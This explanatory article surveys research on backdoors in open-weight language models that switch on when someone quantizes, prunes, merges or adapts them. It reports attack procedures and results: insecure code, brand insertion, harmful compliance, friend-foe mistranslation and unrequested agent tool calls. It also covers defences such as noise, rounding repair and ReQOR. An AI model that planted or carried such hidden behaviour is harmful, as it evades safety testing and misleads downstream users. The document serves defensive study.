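# Backdoors hidden in quantized, merged and fine-tuned open-weight models

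## How open-weight models are changed and shared, and what a backdoor is

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. A developer such as Alibaba, Meta or Mistral trains the model and publishes its weights as files. Other people then make variants of it by compressing it to fit a smaller machine, training it further for a narrower task, blending it with other models, or repackaging it for a different program.

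A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger, is met. Researchers were planting backdoors in image classifiers by 2017, and language models later proved vulnerable too. Modified versions of a model make backdoors harder to guard against, because the version someone runs often has different weights from the version that was tested. Modifying a model can introduce a backdoor, and some modifications can activate one that was dormant in the original.

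Most variants spread through model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download models. The largest is Hugging Face. It had more than 3 million public models, including more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's coverage of Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report (*Hugging Face最新报告*, 2026).

### From the developer to a laptop

Qwen3.6-27B, which was available by April 2026, has about 27 billion weights. The original model is in full precision, which here means 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so the weights alone take up about 54 gigabytes. Developers normally run benchmarks and safety tests on the full-precision version before a release.

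Most laptops cannot hold 54 gigabytes in memory, so a second person, usually a volunteer with no tie to the developer, downloads the release, runs a conversion program and uploads the result as a GGUF file. GGUF is the single-file format, usually holding compressed weights, that llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio use to run models on personal computers. At four bits per weight, the same model needs about 14 gigabytes plus some overhead. Developers do little of this work themselves. Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the hub's summer report. People download Qwen GGUF files about 39.6 million times a month, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

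After compressing a model, people mainly check how much quality it lost. In *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, the pseudonymous tester oobabooga (2026) compared 87 GGUF files of this one model, from seven uploaders, with the 16-bit original. The comparison used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in a text, the original model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability P, and the compressed model gives it a probability Q. The divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The test text contained about 250,000 tokens of code, chat, tool use, science and long documents.

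This is a careful test of fidelity, but it wasn't designed to test security. Because it averages over ordinary text, the result barely changes if the compressed model misbehaves only in rare circumstances. It also uses the original model as the standard of correctness, so a perfect copy of a backdoored original gets a perfect score.

A third person may instead start from the full-precision release, train it on examples such as medical questions or fiction, and publish the result. They mostly check whether the model improved at that task. Some of these variants draw more than a million downloads. In autumn 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, with 7.5 million downloads, and a reworked GGUF version from an individual's account with 1.7 million.

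Somebody then downloads several such fine-tunes and blends their weights, without any training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, count more than 160 merges descended from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The person merging the models tends to look at benchmark scores. Another volunteer may convert the merged model to GGUF, and a laptop owner who downloads the file checks that it loads and gives sensible answers. Hubs increasingly inspect uploads too, but the laptop owner depends on the work of several strangers, and the original safety tests covered only the first model in the chain.

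The length of these chains varies a good deal. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face from the parentage that uploaders recorded. One small tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 models over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies were made directly from IBM's release, and only two of these models, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. A defect in one of those quantized copies would therefore have reached only that copy's users, while a defect in either of the two fine-tunes could have passed to later models. Across Hugging Face, models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them account for only 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025).

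Only 67% of the models in the Laufer dataset had a model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model. The cards of descendants tended to be shorter than those of their parents and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

### What each operation does to the weights

**Quantization** stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. The most widely used GGUF types use roughly two to six bits per weight. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) divides quantization methods into two kinds. Zero-shot methods apply the same rounding rule to every model and need so little computation that users can run them on their own machines. Optimization-based methods, which include the common GGUF types, search for the rounding that causes the least error in a particular model. This takes more computation, so typically one volunteer quantizes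 the model and everyone else downloads the result.

**Pruning** sets to zero the weights judged least important, often those closest to zero already. The model needs less memory or time as a result, provided the software running it can take advantage of the zeros.

**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can change every weight in the model, though usually only slightly.

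An **adapter** achieves a similar effect with fewer computing resources. The base model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. In the most common kind, LoRA, the addition to each large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which has about 16.8 million weights, two thin grids of width 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. People can share the adapter as a separate file or add it permanently to the base model's weights.

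**Merging** combines the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base, without further training. The arithmetic starts from the task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with θ for a full set of weights and τ for a task vector:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

θ_merge = θ_base + λ · A(T(τ₁), …, T(τₙ))

Here T is an optional clean-up of each task vector, such as dropping its smallest entries. A is the rule for combining the vectors, often a weighted average, and λ scales the result. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the first fine-tune and 0.48 in the second. The task vectors' entries for that weight are +0.06 and −0.02, which average +0.02, so with λ at 1 the merged weight is 0.52. Merging repeats this calculation for every weight. The merged model works only if the models being combined are closely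 related. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this requirement as all the models lying in the same "basin", a connected region of settings that work well. Its experiments draw on 27 fine-tunes of one base, Mistral-7B.

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike the other operations, it doesn't require passing weights between the models, so the student can inherit from the teacher only through those outputs.

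### Ordinary and transformation-activated backdoors

An ordinary backdoor has its trigger in the input. The attacker trains a model to behave normally on nearly all inputs but differently when, for example, the prompt contains a certain phrase. In one version, which researchers call backdoor unalignment, the model refuses dangerous requests, as safety training intends, but complies when the phrase appears. The attacker can plant such behaviour by slipping a small number of doctored examples into the training data.

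A transformation-activated backdoor is activated by something the user does to the model. In the attack that Egashira and colleagues studied, the attacker publishes a full-precision model that behaves well, and an honest volunteer triggers the backdoor by converting the model to GGUF. The compressed model may then write insecure code, insert particular content into its answers, or refuse harmless requests, without anyone typing a secret phrase. Merging, pruning or fine-tuning can in principle trigger a backdoor as quantization does here.

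The difference matters most for testing. An ordinary backdoor is already active in the file being tested, so a tester who tried the right phrase would see it work. With a transformation-activated backdoor, a tester could try every possible prompt on the full-precision model and see nothing wrong, because the model misbehaves only after its weights are rounded. Some attacks need both a transformation and a trigger phrase. The backdoor that Chen and colleagues describe activates only when someone has merged the model with others and the prompt contains the phrase.

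The word "backdoor" implies that somebody intended a behaviour and concealed it, so not every unwelcome change in a variant is a backdoor. Compression can make a model perform worse by accident. Many fine-tunes remove a model's refusals, which may be objectionable, but their creators disclose this in the models' names.

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. If 850 of 1,000 coding requests produce insecure code, the rate is 85%. Models without a backdoor also sometimes write insecure code, so readers need the rate for a clean model too. The useful comparison for an ordinary backdoor is between inputs with and without the trigger, while for a transformation-activated one it is between the model before and after the transformation. If the rate is near normal before the transformation and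 high afterwards, the attack is both effective and well hidden. Rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly, since one study may count any mention of a brand name as a success while another requires a full answer to a dangerous question.

### Where the harm can sit

What people download as "a model" is usually a bundle of files, and harm can sit in three different parts of it.

A backdoor can be in the model's weights. Weights are only numbers and cannot run as a program, so the backdoor acts through the model's output. It can make the model give bad advice, write flawed code, or issue a harmful command if the user has connected the model to tools that carry out commands. A person can't spot such a backdoor by reading the file, and a virus scanner has no known malicious code to match.

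A model file can also contain harmful code that runs when the file is loaded. Some serialization formats, which define how a model is written to a file and read back, allow the file to include program instructions. Python's pickle is a well-known example. The code runs before the model produces any output and has the same access to the computer as the program loading it, so it can steal passwords or install other software. This is much closer to conventional malware than to anything specific to machine learning.

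The last place is the text and settings distributed with the weights: default instructions, configuration values, and the chat template that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A chat template is technically a small program, but it normally arranges text, and a malicious one can do harm by adding instructions that the user never sees. The weights may then be bit-for-bit identical to those of a trustworthy release.

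Checking one of these places does not show that the others are safe. A file format that stores only numbers prevents code from running when the model is loaded, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Conversion also affects the three places differently. When a volunteer converts a model to GGUF, malicious loading code in the original threatens the volunteer's computer but does not normally pass into the new file. The new file contains a rounded version of the weights and usually a copy of the chat template.

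### What the attacker controls

Most published attacks share a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can choose the training data and training method for one model or file before publishing it, but controls nothing after the download. Honest people then convert, merge and run it with standard tools that the attacker cannot alter.

Studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows or controls. Egashira and colleagues assume the attacker knows the quantization method, or the set of methods a volunteer might choose from. This is a mild assumption, since llama.cpp is public and anyone can run the same conversion and inspect the result. Merging is harder to test in advance. In the scenario of Chen and colleagues, a hub tests the attacker's model before a developer merges it, and the attacker doesn't know the hub's detection method, the merging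 method, or the other models in the merge. The attacker can assume only that those models share a base. An earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, assumed control of every model in the merge, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic.

The attacker can be the original developer, a volunteer who uploads a tampered GGUF of a clean model, or someone who publishes a single adapter. If the backdoor depends on a phrase in the input, someone must supply that phrase after the model is downloaded. The attacker must either choose a phrase that ordinary users will type anyway or find a way to send text to the finished model, for instance as a customer of a public service that runs it. A backdoor that needs only quantization activates when someone else quantizes the model, so no one has to supply a phrase.

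## Backdoors that activate when a model is compressed

Quantization can switch on a backdoor because rounding discards information. A quantizer that stores weights in steps of 0.1 turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3, so the original weight can't be recovered from the rounded file. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies two inputs by their weights and fires when the sum exceeds 0.57. If both inputs are 1 and both weights are 0.26, the sum is 0.52 and the unit doesn't fire. If the user then quantizes the model and changes nothing else, both weights become 0.3, the sum becomes 0.6, and the unit fires.

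### Many models, one compressed form

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, put this in general terms. Let Q be a fixed quantization method and Q(M) the quantized version of a model M. The full-precision models that all turn into Q(M) form the set

E_Q(M) = { M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M) }

Their name for it is a quantization behavioral equivalence class, which takes some care to read, because the members are certain to behave alike only after quantization. When the quantizer rounds each weight separately, every weight has its own range, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U, in which it can move without changing its rounded value. For a model with d weights the set is then

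E_Q(M) = [L₁, U₁] × [L₂, U₂] × … × [L_d, U_d]

which is a box with one side per weight. In the example d is 2, and the box is a square whose sides run from 0.25 to 0.35. The line on which the two weights add up to 0.57 cuts off one corner, about a quarter of the area. Models in that corner are silent in full precision and models in the rest of the square fire. Quantization turns every one of them into the same model, which fires.

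Dardini and colleagues also prove that full-precision models in the same set can behave differently. At least one weight's range has some width. If a weight with such a range affects the output, moving it within the range changes the full-precision model's output without changing the quantized model. The proof guarantees only that some difference exists, and the difference could be too small to matter. Experiments are needed to determine whether a harmful quantized model has a full-precision model in its set that looks harmless and works well.

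### Training a model to change when someone rounds it

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage procedure for attacking language models, which several later attacks follow. First, the attacker trains the harmful behaviour into the model, so it misbehaves both before and after quantization. Next, the attacker finds the range in which each weight can move without changing the quantized model. Finally, the attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again while keeping every weight inside its range.

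In the example, the first stage sets both weights to 0.34, so they add up to 0.68 and the unit fires. The second stage finds the limits 0.25 and 0.35, and the third lowers both weights to 0.26.

The third stage can fail if the ranges are so narrow that no setting inside them makes the model behave normally. Egashira and colleagues found good settings in their experiments, but they don't guarantee that one always exists. Finer quantization generally narrows the ranges. Targeting several quantizers at once also narrows them, because each weight must then stay within its range for every quantizer. Suppose a second quantizer uses steps of 0.08, so that everything from 0.28 to 0.36 becomes 0.32. The two ranges overlap only from 0.28 to 0.35, so the lowest sum the attacker can now reach is 0.56, barely under the threshold.

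### From image classifiers to language models

Early experiments used image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) first checked that quantization does not cause serious damage by accident. They added random noise to the weights of a small image network 40 times, and quantizing the noisy copies lowered accuracy by little more than ten points at worst. They then trained networks to perform well in full precision and badly once quantized. On a test with ten image classes, one of these networks was 93.2% accurate at 32 bits and 10.0% accurate at eight bits, the same as guessing. A clean copy scored 93.6% at both precisions.

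A narrower version of the attack targeted a single class. The network recognised 98.9% of the pictures in that class at full precision and none at eight bits, while its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92%. Overall accuracy fell by nine points, so a user who looked only at the average would see a network that had compressed rather poorly.

Hong and colleagues trained the good and bad versions together. Ma and colleagues later argued that this was unstable and split the training into steps. The 2024 attack on language models built on their method. It covered five models with one to seven billion weights, and in most tests a single doctored model worked against three quantizers, the eight-bit LLM.int8() and the four-bit FP4 and NF4. Users can apply all three themselves with Hugging Face's standard software.

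The clearest case was StarCoder-3b, a coding model that is now well out of date. The original model wrote code free of four kinds of Python vulnerability 70.5% of the time. The doctored version did so 82.6% of the time in full precision, so someone comparing models on security would have had a reason to pick it. Its rate fell to 2.8% at eight bits and 5.6% in NF4. Its score on a general programming test barely changed. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) targets the same simple quantizers but changes how the attacker trains the behaviour in and out.

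### Why GGUF looked safer

Those quantizers are simple enough to predict exactly. They split the weights into blocks, divide each block by its largest weight, and round every result to the nearest value in a fixed list, which has at most sixteen entries with four bits. An attacker who leaves the largest weight in a block unchanged keeps the block's scale fixed, and can then calculate how far each of the other weights can move and still round to the same value.

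The most common GGUF types, called k-quants, handle 256 weights at a time, in sub-blocks of 16 or 32. For each sub-block, the quantizer tries several slightly different grids and keeps the one with the smallest error, counting errors in important weights more heavily. It then rounds the grid settings themselves to save space. If an attacker slightly changes one weight, the quantizer may choose a different grid, which may make an unchanged neighbour round to a different value. The set E_Q(M) is therefore no longer a box whose sides anyone can calculate in advance. Before 2025 nobody had published an attack on a quantizer of this kind, and its complexity looked like a possible defence.

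In *Mind the Gap*, their 2025 study of GGUF, Egashira and colleagues avoided the difficulty by not requiring exactness. They estimated a range for each weight from its rounding error and accepted that some weights would round differently. Roughly 80% kept their rounded values, which was enough for the attack to work. They tested three models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on nine k-quant types of two to six bits. The table gives the results for Llama when the attacker targets all nine types at once. Each column is a separate attack, the figures are percentages, and the digit after the Q is the nominal number of bits.

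| Version of the model | Insecure code | Brand name inserted | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 28.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attacked, full precision | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Attacked, Q2_K | 76.9 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| Attacked, Q3_K_S | 88.7 | 23.9 | 21.1 |
| Attacked, Q3_K_L | 75.0 | 62.1 | 31.7 |
| Attacked, Q4_K_M | 63.9 | 77.1 | 23.4 |
| Attacked, Q5_K_S | 63.3 | 85.9 | 22.6 |
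| Attacked, Q6_K | 69.2 | 55.9 | 23.5 |

The study's headline figures are the largest gaps between the attacked model in full precision and one of its quantized versions: 88.7 points for insecure code, 85.0 for the brand name and 30.1 for refusals. Each comes from a different file type. For the Q4_K_M file, the gaps were 63.9, 76.2 and 21.8 points, which are smaller but still concerning.

Using more bits helped less than one might expect. Each extra bit roughly halves the ranges, but the six-bit version still wrote insecure code in 69.2% of cases. The two-bit version also lost a lot of general knowledge, which the authors attribute mainly to the coarse rounding.

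A further test used four small, safety-trained chat models. In full precision, the attacked versions complied with 0% to 14.7% of harmful requests, close to the original models' rates or lower. After quantization to Q4_K_M, they complied with 75.0% to 93.7%. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, and they rarely refused harmless requests, so ordinary use would have revealed little of the attack.

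### Friend and foe in translation

Users soon notice a chatbot that keeps mentioning a hamburger chain. Dardini and colleagues looked for a rarer and more serious behaviour. They trained two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with a little over a billion weights, on military-style English radio messages and their Ukrainian translations. The poisoned examples translated reports of an enemy at a certain position as reports of an ally there.

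At 16 bits, neither finished model swapped any friend-or-foe terms in the test. Quantized to eight bits, NLLB-200 swapped 55.96% of them and M2M100 swapped 83.32%. In NF4, they swapped 82.27% and 85.02%. The rest of the translation remained usable, although quantization lowered BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, by two to six points.

These models are older than the chat models most people now run and have a different architecture, in which one part of the network reads the source sentence and another writes the translation. The result therefore extends the attack to a kind of model that the earlier studies had not tried. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen in the field. Another language model wrote the messages from templates, with a small vocabulary for friend and enemy, and a swap is easier to learn from such regular sentences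 than from real radio traffic. The paper reports only one run of each experiment and gives no margins of error. It also acknowledges that a strict quality check could detect the loss in BLEU.

The same paper reports a political version, in which two models with about a billion weights each summarise news. After quantization, an automatic classifier placed their summaries 0.22 to 0.33 further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift is the distance between two trained slants, because the last training stage used left-leaning examples. The paper does not establish that the full-precision models were neutral.

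### Tool calls that nobody asked for

In all these cases a person still reads the output. An agent, a model connected to tools, writes structured requests that another program carries out, often before anyone has checked them. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, were the first to try quantization backdoors on agents. When they used the 2024 method, the backdoor worked, but the quantized agent no longer handled ordinary requests properly. It made too many tool calls on 70% of them, about five on average where the task needed one. Their own version changes less of the network and keeps most of the agent's ability.

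They tested the attack on six models of 1.5 to 9 billion weights, with three behaviours: calling a tool that the task did not need, inserting a marker into an otherwise correct call, and recommending a particular travel company. This attack requires a trigger in the input as well as quantization. In full precision, none of the models misbehaved on triggered inputs. After quantization, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Each figure comes from whichever of three quantizers worked best for the attack, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

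The more striking result comes from a small demonstration in the paper's appendix. Liu and Yan ran a model with nine billion weights on two servers from identical files. The only difference was whether the software loaded the weights at 16 bits or in NF4. The model had four tools, including one for submitting diagnostic reports. The prompt was a harmless question about the return on an investment and did not contain the trigger. In all ten runs at 16 bits, the model called the investment calculator and stopped. In all ten NF4 runs, it made the same call and then called the diagnostic tool nine times with made-up identifiers.

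A split of ten out of ten against none out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu and Yan set the model's randomness to zero. At that setting the model gives much the same answer every time, so ten runs of one prompt amount to little more than one. A second request, to search the web for facts about Mars, produced the same split, but the evidence still comes from one model and a handful of invented tools.

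The demonstration also exposed a gap in the paper's main tests. Those tests recorded no calls to the diagnostic tool without the trigger, but the tool was not listed for ordinary requests, so the model had no chance to misuse it. A company that connects an agent to its systems would probably list all of its tools.

### Pruning as a trigger

Pruning also makes models identical if they differ only in the weights it removes. Suppose the earlier unit, which fires above 0.57, has weights of 0.60 and −0.05. They add up to 0.55, so the unit does not fire. Pruning removes the weight closest to zero, which leaves 0.60, and the unit fires.

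*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that activates when a user prunes the model. The attacker puts the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning will probably keep, and hides it with a correction in weights that pruning will probably delete. Pruning the model removes the correction and exposes the harmful behaviour.

The attacker must predict which weights a user's pruning software will delete. The study covered the three pruning algorithms available in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signals that reach it when the model processes sample text. SparseGPT uses a related score and then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions. The three algorithms rank weights similarly enough that the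 attacker can use one estimate for all of them. In most settings, pruning deleted more than 99% of the weights that held the correction, even when the user's sample text differed from the attacker's.

The experiments covered five chat models of seven to nine billion weights. In the three models with the highest success rates, one for each attack, pruning raised compliance with harmful requests from 9.3% to 95.7%, refusal of harmless requests from 2.1% to 98.7%, and insertion of a brand name from 0.1% to 99.5%.

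Pruning damages clean models too, so an attacked model should be compared with a clean one pruned the same way. After one kind of Wanda pruning, a clean Llama 3.1 8B complied with 29.3% of harmful requests, up from 7.3%. With SparseGPT pruning that deletes two of every four weights, the attack added almost nothing, as the attacked Llama complied with 19.3% of harmful requests and the clean one with 18.7%. The attack also inserted the brand name in only 4.7% of answers in that setting. It may be least dependable there because SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, which makes the outcome harder to foresee.

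Quantizing a pruned model did not make it safe. When an attacked Qwen2.5-7B was pruned and then quantized, the attack success rates were between 85% and 128% of those after pruning alone. Fine-tuning can also trigger a backdoor, but through a different mechanism, which a later section covers.

### How much depends on small models and favourable conditions

None of the language models in these experiments had more than nine billion weights, a third of the size of Qwen3.6-27B, the previous section's example. Dardini and colleagues restrict their claims to models of about a billion weights, and Liu and Yan note that they did not test models of between 30 and 70 billion. A larger model gives the attacker more weights to adjust but also more behaviour to keep intact, and these experiments don't show which matters more.

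The researchers also made all the attacked models themselves, and Liu and Yan say they are not accusing any published model. The attacks assume that people test the full-precision release and then trust the converted model without testing it. Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that testing the quantized models for the targeted behaviour would have exposed it in all their experiments. Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding can also undo some attacks, as the next section explains.

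### Guessing what the user will do

The attacker also has to anticipate which quantization method a user will choose. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an insider, who knows what the target organisation uses, from an outsider, who publishes on a hub and can only target common methods. To test what happens when the attacker guesses wrong, they designed the translation attack for eight-bit quantization and then quantized the models in other ways. NLLB-200 swapped 83.99% of friend-or-foe terms at eight bits and 46.33% in NF4, but only 5.12% in FP4, although NF4 and FP4 both use four bits. M2M100 fell from 86.44% at eight bits to 5.46% in NF4. The planted slant in the two news-summary models disappeared completely in NF4.

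How a quantizer works explains some of this unevenness. Liu and Yan tried their agent attack on two other methods common on servers, AWQ and GPTQ. AWQ chooses its scales from sample text and then rounds each weight independently, so each weight still has a range of values that round to the same result. The attack succeeded in 87% of cases. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each error. A weight's final value therefore depends on other weights, so it no longer has a fixed range of its own, and the attack never succeeded.

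GPTQ also appears vulnerable to some of these attacks. In the GGUF study, Egashira and colleagues tried their approximate method on GPTQ as well, using the smallest of their three models. Insecure code rose from 4.0% in full precision to 57.4% after quantization, but the brand name appeared in just over 1% of answers. Perhaps insecure code is the easier target because models already write a fair amount of it. *Mind the Gap* left GPTQ's vulnerability partly unresolved. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer attack, which covers GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF, as the first to work consistently on the more sophisticated quantizers.

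An attacker who targets GGUF users has little need to guess which quantization type they will choose, since one doctored model worked on all nine k-quant types. The study left out the i-quants, another family of GGUF types, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the user's settings. The attacker publishes only an adapter, for use with a base model that a trustworthy party released. If W is the base model's weights and ΔW is what the adapter adds, a tester working in full precision runs W + ΔW, while a user who has quantized the base model to save memory runs Q(W) + ΔW. The two differ only by the base model's rounding error, Q(W) − W, and Li and colleagues trained adapters to respond to that error. Checking that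 the base model is genuine would not help, because the attacker never changes it.

The researchers attacked three kinds of adapter, each of which makes a decision that other software acts on. One moderates content, one judges the sentiment of financial news, and one picks which function to call. Each attack targets a single class of input, such as requests about a restricted subject, and needs no special phrase. In full precision, the moderation adapter passed 7.33% of the prohibited requests as safe, the same rate as the benign adapter it imitated. With the base model quantized to four bits, it passed between 47.67% and 94.00%, depending on which of five quantization methods the researchers used. The other two adapters made the attacker's choice in at least 88% of targeted cases under all five methods.

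Li and colleagues had trained against those five methods, so results from software not used in the training are more informative. With GGUF's Q4_K_M, the financial adapter gave the attacker's answer in 44.00% of targeted cases and the function-calling adapter in 55.20%, against 1.67% and zero for benign adapters. Two other four-bit toolkits produced rates between 40.33% and 77.80%. At eight bits, where rounding errors are much smaller, the rates were only 12% to 16%. A simpler version, trained against NF4 alone, worked very well under NF4 but never passed 43% under the other four methods. Not knowing the quantizer therefore still makes the attack less effective, but by much less than the translation results would suggest.

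People often add an adapter permanently to the base model and then quantize the combined weights, so the rounding error is no longer the one the adapter learned to recognise. When Li and colleagues did this, average success across the five methods fell from 75% to 54% for moderation, from 99% to 43% for financial news and from 94% to 63% for function calls. Results varied widely by method, with the function-calling attack succeeding in 1.6% of cases with AWQ and 98.4% with plain rounding.

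## Defences against backdoors activated by compression

The simplest defence is to test the compressed model that people will run. Dardini and colleagues list four conditions under which their attack succeeds: security testing takes place at full precision, the user quantizes the model afterwards, the harmful behaviour looks like an ordinary weakness of the model, and standard quality scores stay within acceptable limits. Testing after quantization removes the first two conditions. More thorough testing at full precision is no substitute, because most methods cannot detect such a backdoor before compression, according to *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026). That paper presents a defence for image classifiers against backdoors activated by quantization or pruning.

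Testing the compressed model easily catches frequent behaviour that testers thought to look for. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) applied the 2024 attack to a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model complied with none of their harmful requests at full precision and with 82% after quantization, so trying even ten such requests on the quantized model would almost certainly have exposed the attack.

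Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that it responds normally to all of n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the behaviour affects one prompt in a thousand, a test with 150 prompts misses it 86% of the time. A test of harmful requests also doesn't measure whether the model writes insecure code. If the backdoor needs both quantization and a trigger phrase, as in Liu and Yan's attack on agents, the tester would have to guess the phrase.

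Testing doesn't remove the third condition either. Someone who sees a small translation model confuse friend and foe may take it for a typical small-model mistake. Running the same prompts through the full-precision version helps, since an error that appears only after quantization is more suspicious.

The test also has to use the same precision and adapters as the finished system. For example, the disguised adapter that Li and colleagues built would look normal in a test on a full-precision base model.

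### Changing how the weights round

Most repairs exploit these attacks' reliance on precisely set weights. In the earlier example, the attacker hid the backdoor by setting both weights to 0.26, which rounds up to 0.3. A small change that takes them below 0.25 makes them round down to 0.2 instead.

The defender provides that push by adding random noise, a small random number, to each weight before quantizing as usual. If the noise lowers one of the two weights from 0.26 to 0.24, that weight rounds to 0.2 instead of 0.3. The sum is then 0.5, below the threshold of 0.57, and the unit does not activate.

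Choosing the amount of noise is difficult. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tried noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on image classifiers. For a MobileNetV2 network sorting pictures into 200 classes, a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced accuracy from just under 50% to 1.3%. A standard deviation of 0.001 left accuracy at 48.1% and cut attack success from 98.0% to 6.5%. On a ResNet-18 network sorting the same pictures, however, that amount left attack success at 28.0%.

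*Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) introduced EFRAP for image classifiers. EFRAP decides whether to round each weight up or down. It tends to choose the farther value where the rounding error is large, as it is for 0.26, but rounds to the nearest value if doing otherwise would disturb the layer's normal output. When Yang and colleagues tested EFRAP on ResNet-18 with the 200-class pictures, it reduced attack success from more than 96% to between 0.3% and 6.8%, across two attacks and two precisions. It did much worse on a VGG13 network that sorted pictures into ten classes, where one attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time at eight bits.

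Language models are a harder case because they generate text one token at a time, so small errors accumulate. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantGuard, which uses a small set of ordinary text to learn how to round a model's weights. It is trained to reverse the rounding of weights with large errors while keeping both the model's output probabilities and its weights close to the originals. An unmodified quantizer then rounds the weights. In the paper's own tests on six models, attack success fell to about the level of a clean model. The same researchers also developed FlipGuard, which alters the weights with the largest rounding errors and needs no training.

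QVec, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, starts by quantizing the model once to see how far each weight moves. If W is the full-precision model and Q(W) the quantized one, then

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α · δ

and the defender quantizes W′ instead of W. The number α sets the strength of the correction. In the example, each weight moves from 0.26 to 0.3, so δ is 0.04. With α at 0.3, each weight becomes 0.26 − 0.012 = 0.248, which rounds to 0.2. The new sum is 0.4 and the unit doesn't fire.

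Yang and colleagues interpret δ as a task vector for the harmful behaviour. They found that the behaviour appeared gradually as they moved a model from W towards Q(W), which fits that interpretation. With simple rounding, though, QVec works much like the other repairs. It multiplies each weight's distance from its rounded value by 1 + α, so a weight rounds differently if that larger distance exceeds half a step. At an α of 0.3, this changes the rounding of every weight whose rounding error is more than 77% of the maximum. If errors are evenly spread, that is about 23% of all weights, in clean parts of the model as well as in the backdoor, so QVec can reduce accuracy substantially.

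### Restoring the original computation

ReQOR, which Seo and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves the rounded weights unchanged and corrects their output. In the example, the full-precision sum is 0.52 and the quantized sum is 0.60. ReQOR would keep the weights at 0.3 and add −0.08 to the quantized sum.

A real layer produces thousands of numbers, so the difference between its two versions is a list of thousands of corrections. To measure it, Seo and colleagues ran the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and recorded the input x that reached each layer. They then gave that same input to the full-precision layer, f_F, and the quantized layer, f_Q:

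c(x) = f_F(x) − f_Q(x)

Using one input for both matters, because otherwise the difference would include errors carried over from earlier layers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in which these differences are largest. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of a difference lying along the chosen directions, the repaired layer is

f_repaired(x) = f_Q(x) + c(x) · P

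The correction takes the form of an adapter, so the full-precision model is no longer needed once the adapter exists. The choice of directions mattered. On an attacked Gemma-2-2B, restoring the 32 main directions in each layer cut compliance with harmful requests from 88.9% to zero, while restoring 32 random directions from the same set of differences cut it only to 85.4%.

ReQOR can also restore every observed direction, but across four models this saved no memory on average compared with running the 16-bit original, which never had an active backdoor. The quantized versions averaged 2.81 GiB, which rose to 2.90 GiB with 32 directions restored and 4.90 GiB with all of them. The same models averaged 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. Restoring every direction takes less memory when fewer calibration prompts are used, but the 32-direction version is more practical.

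### How the repairs compare

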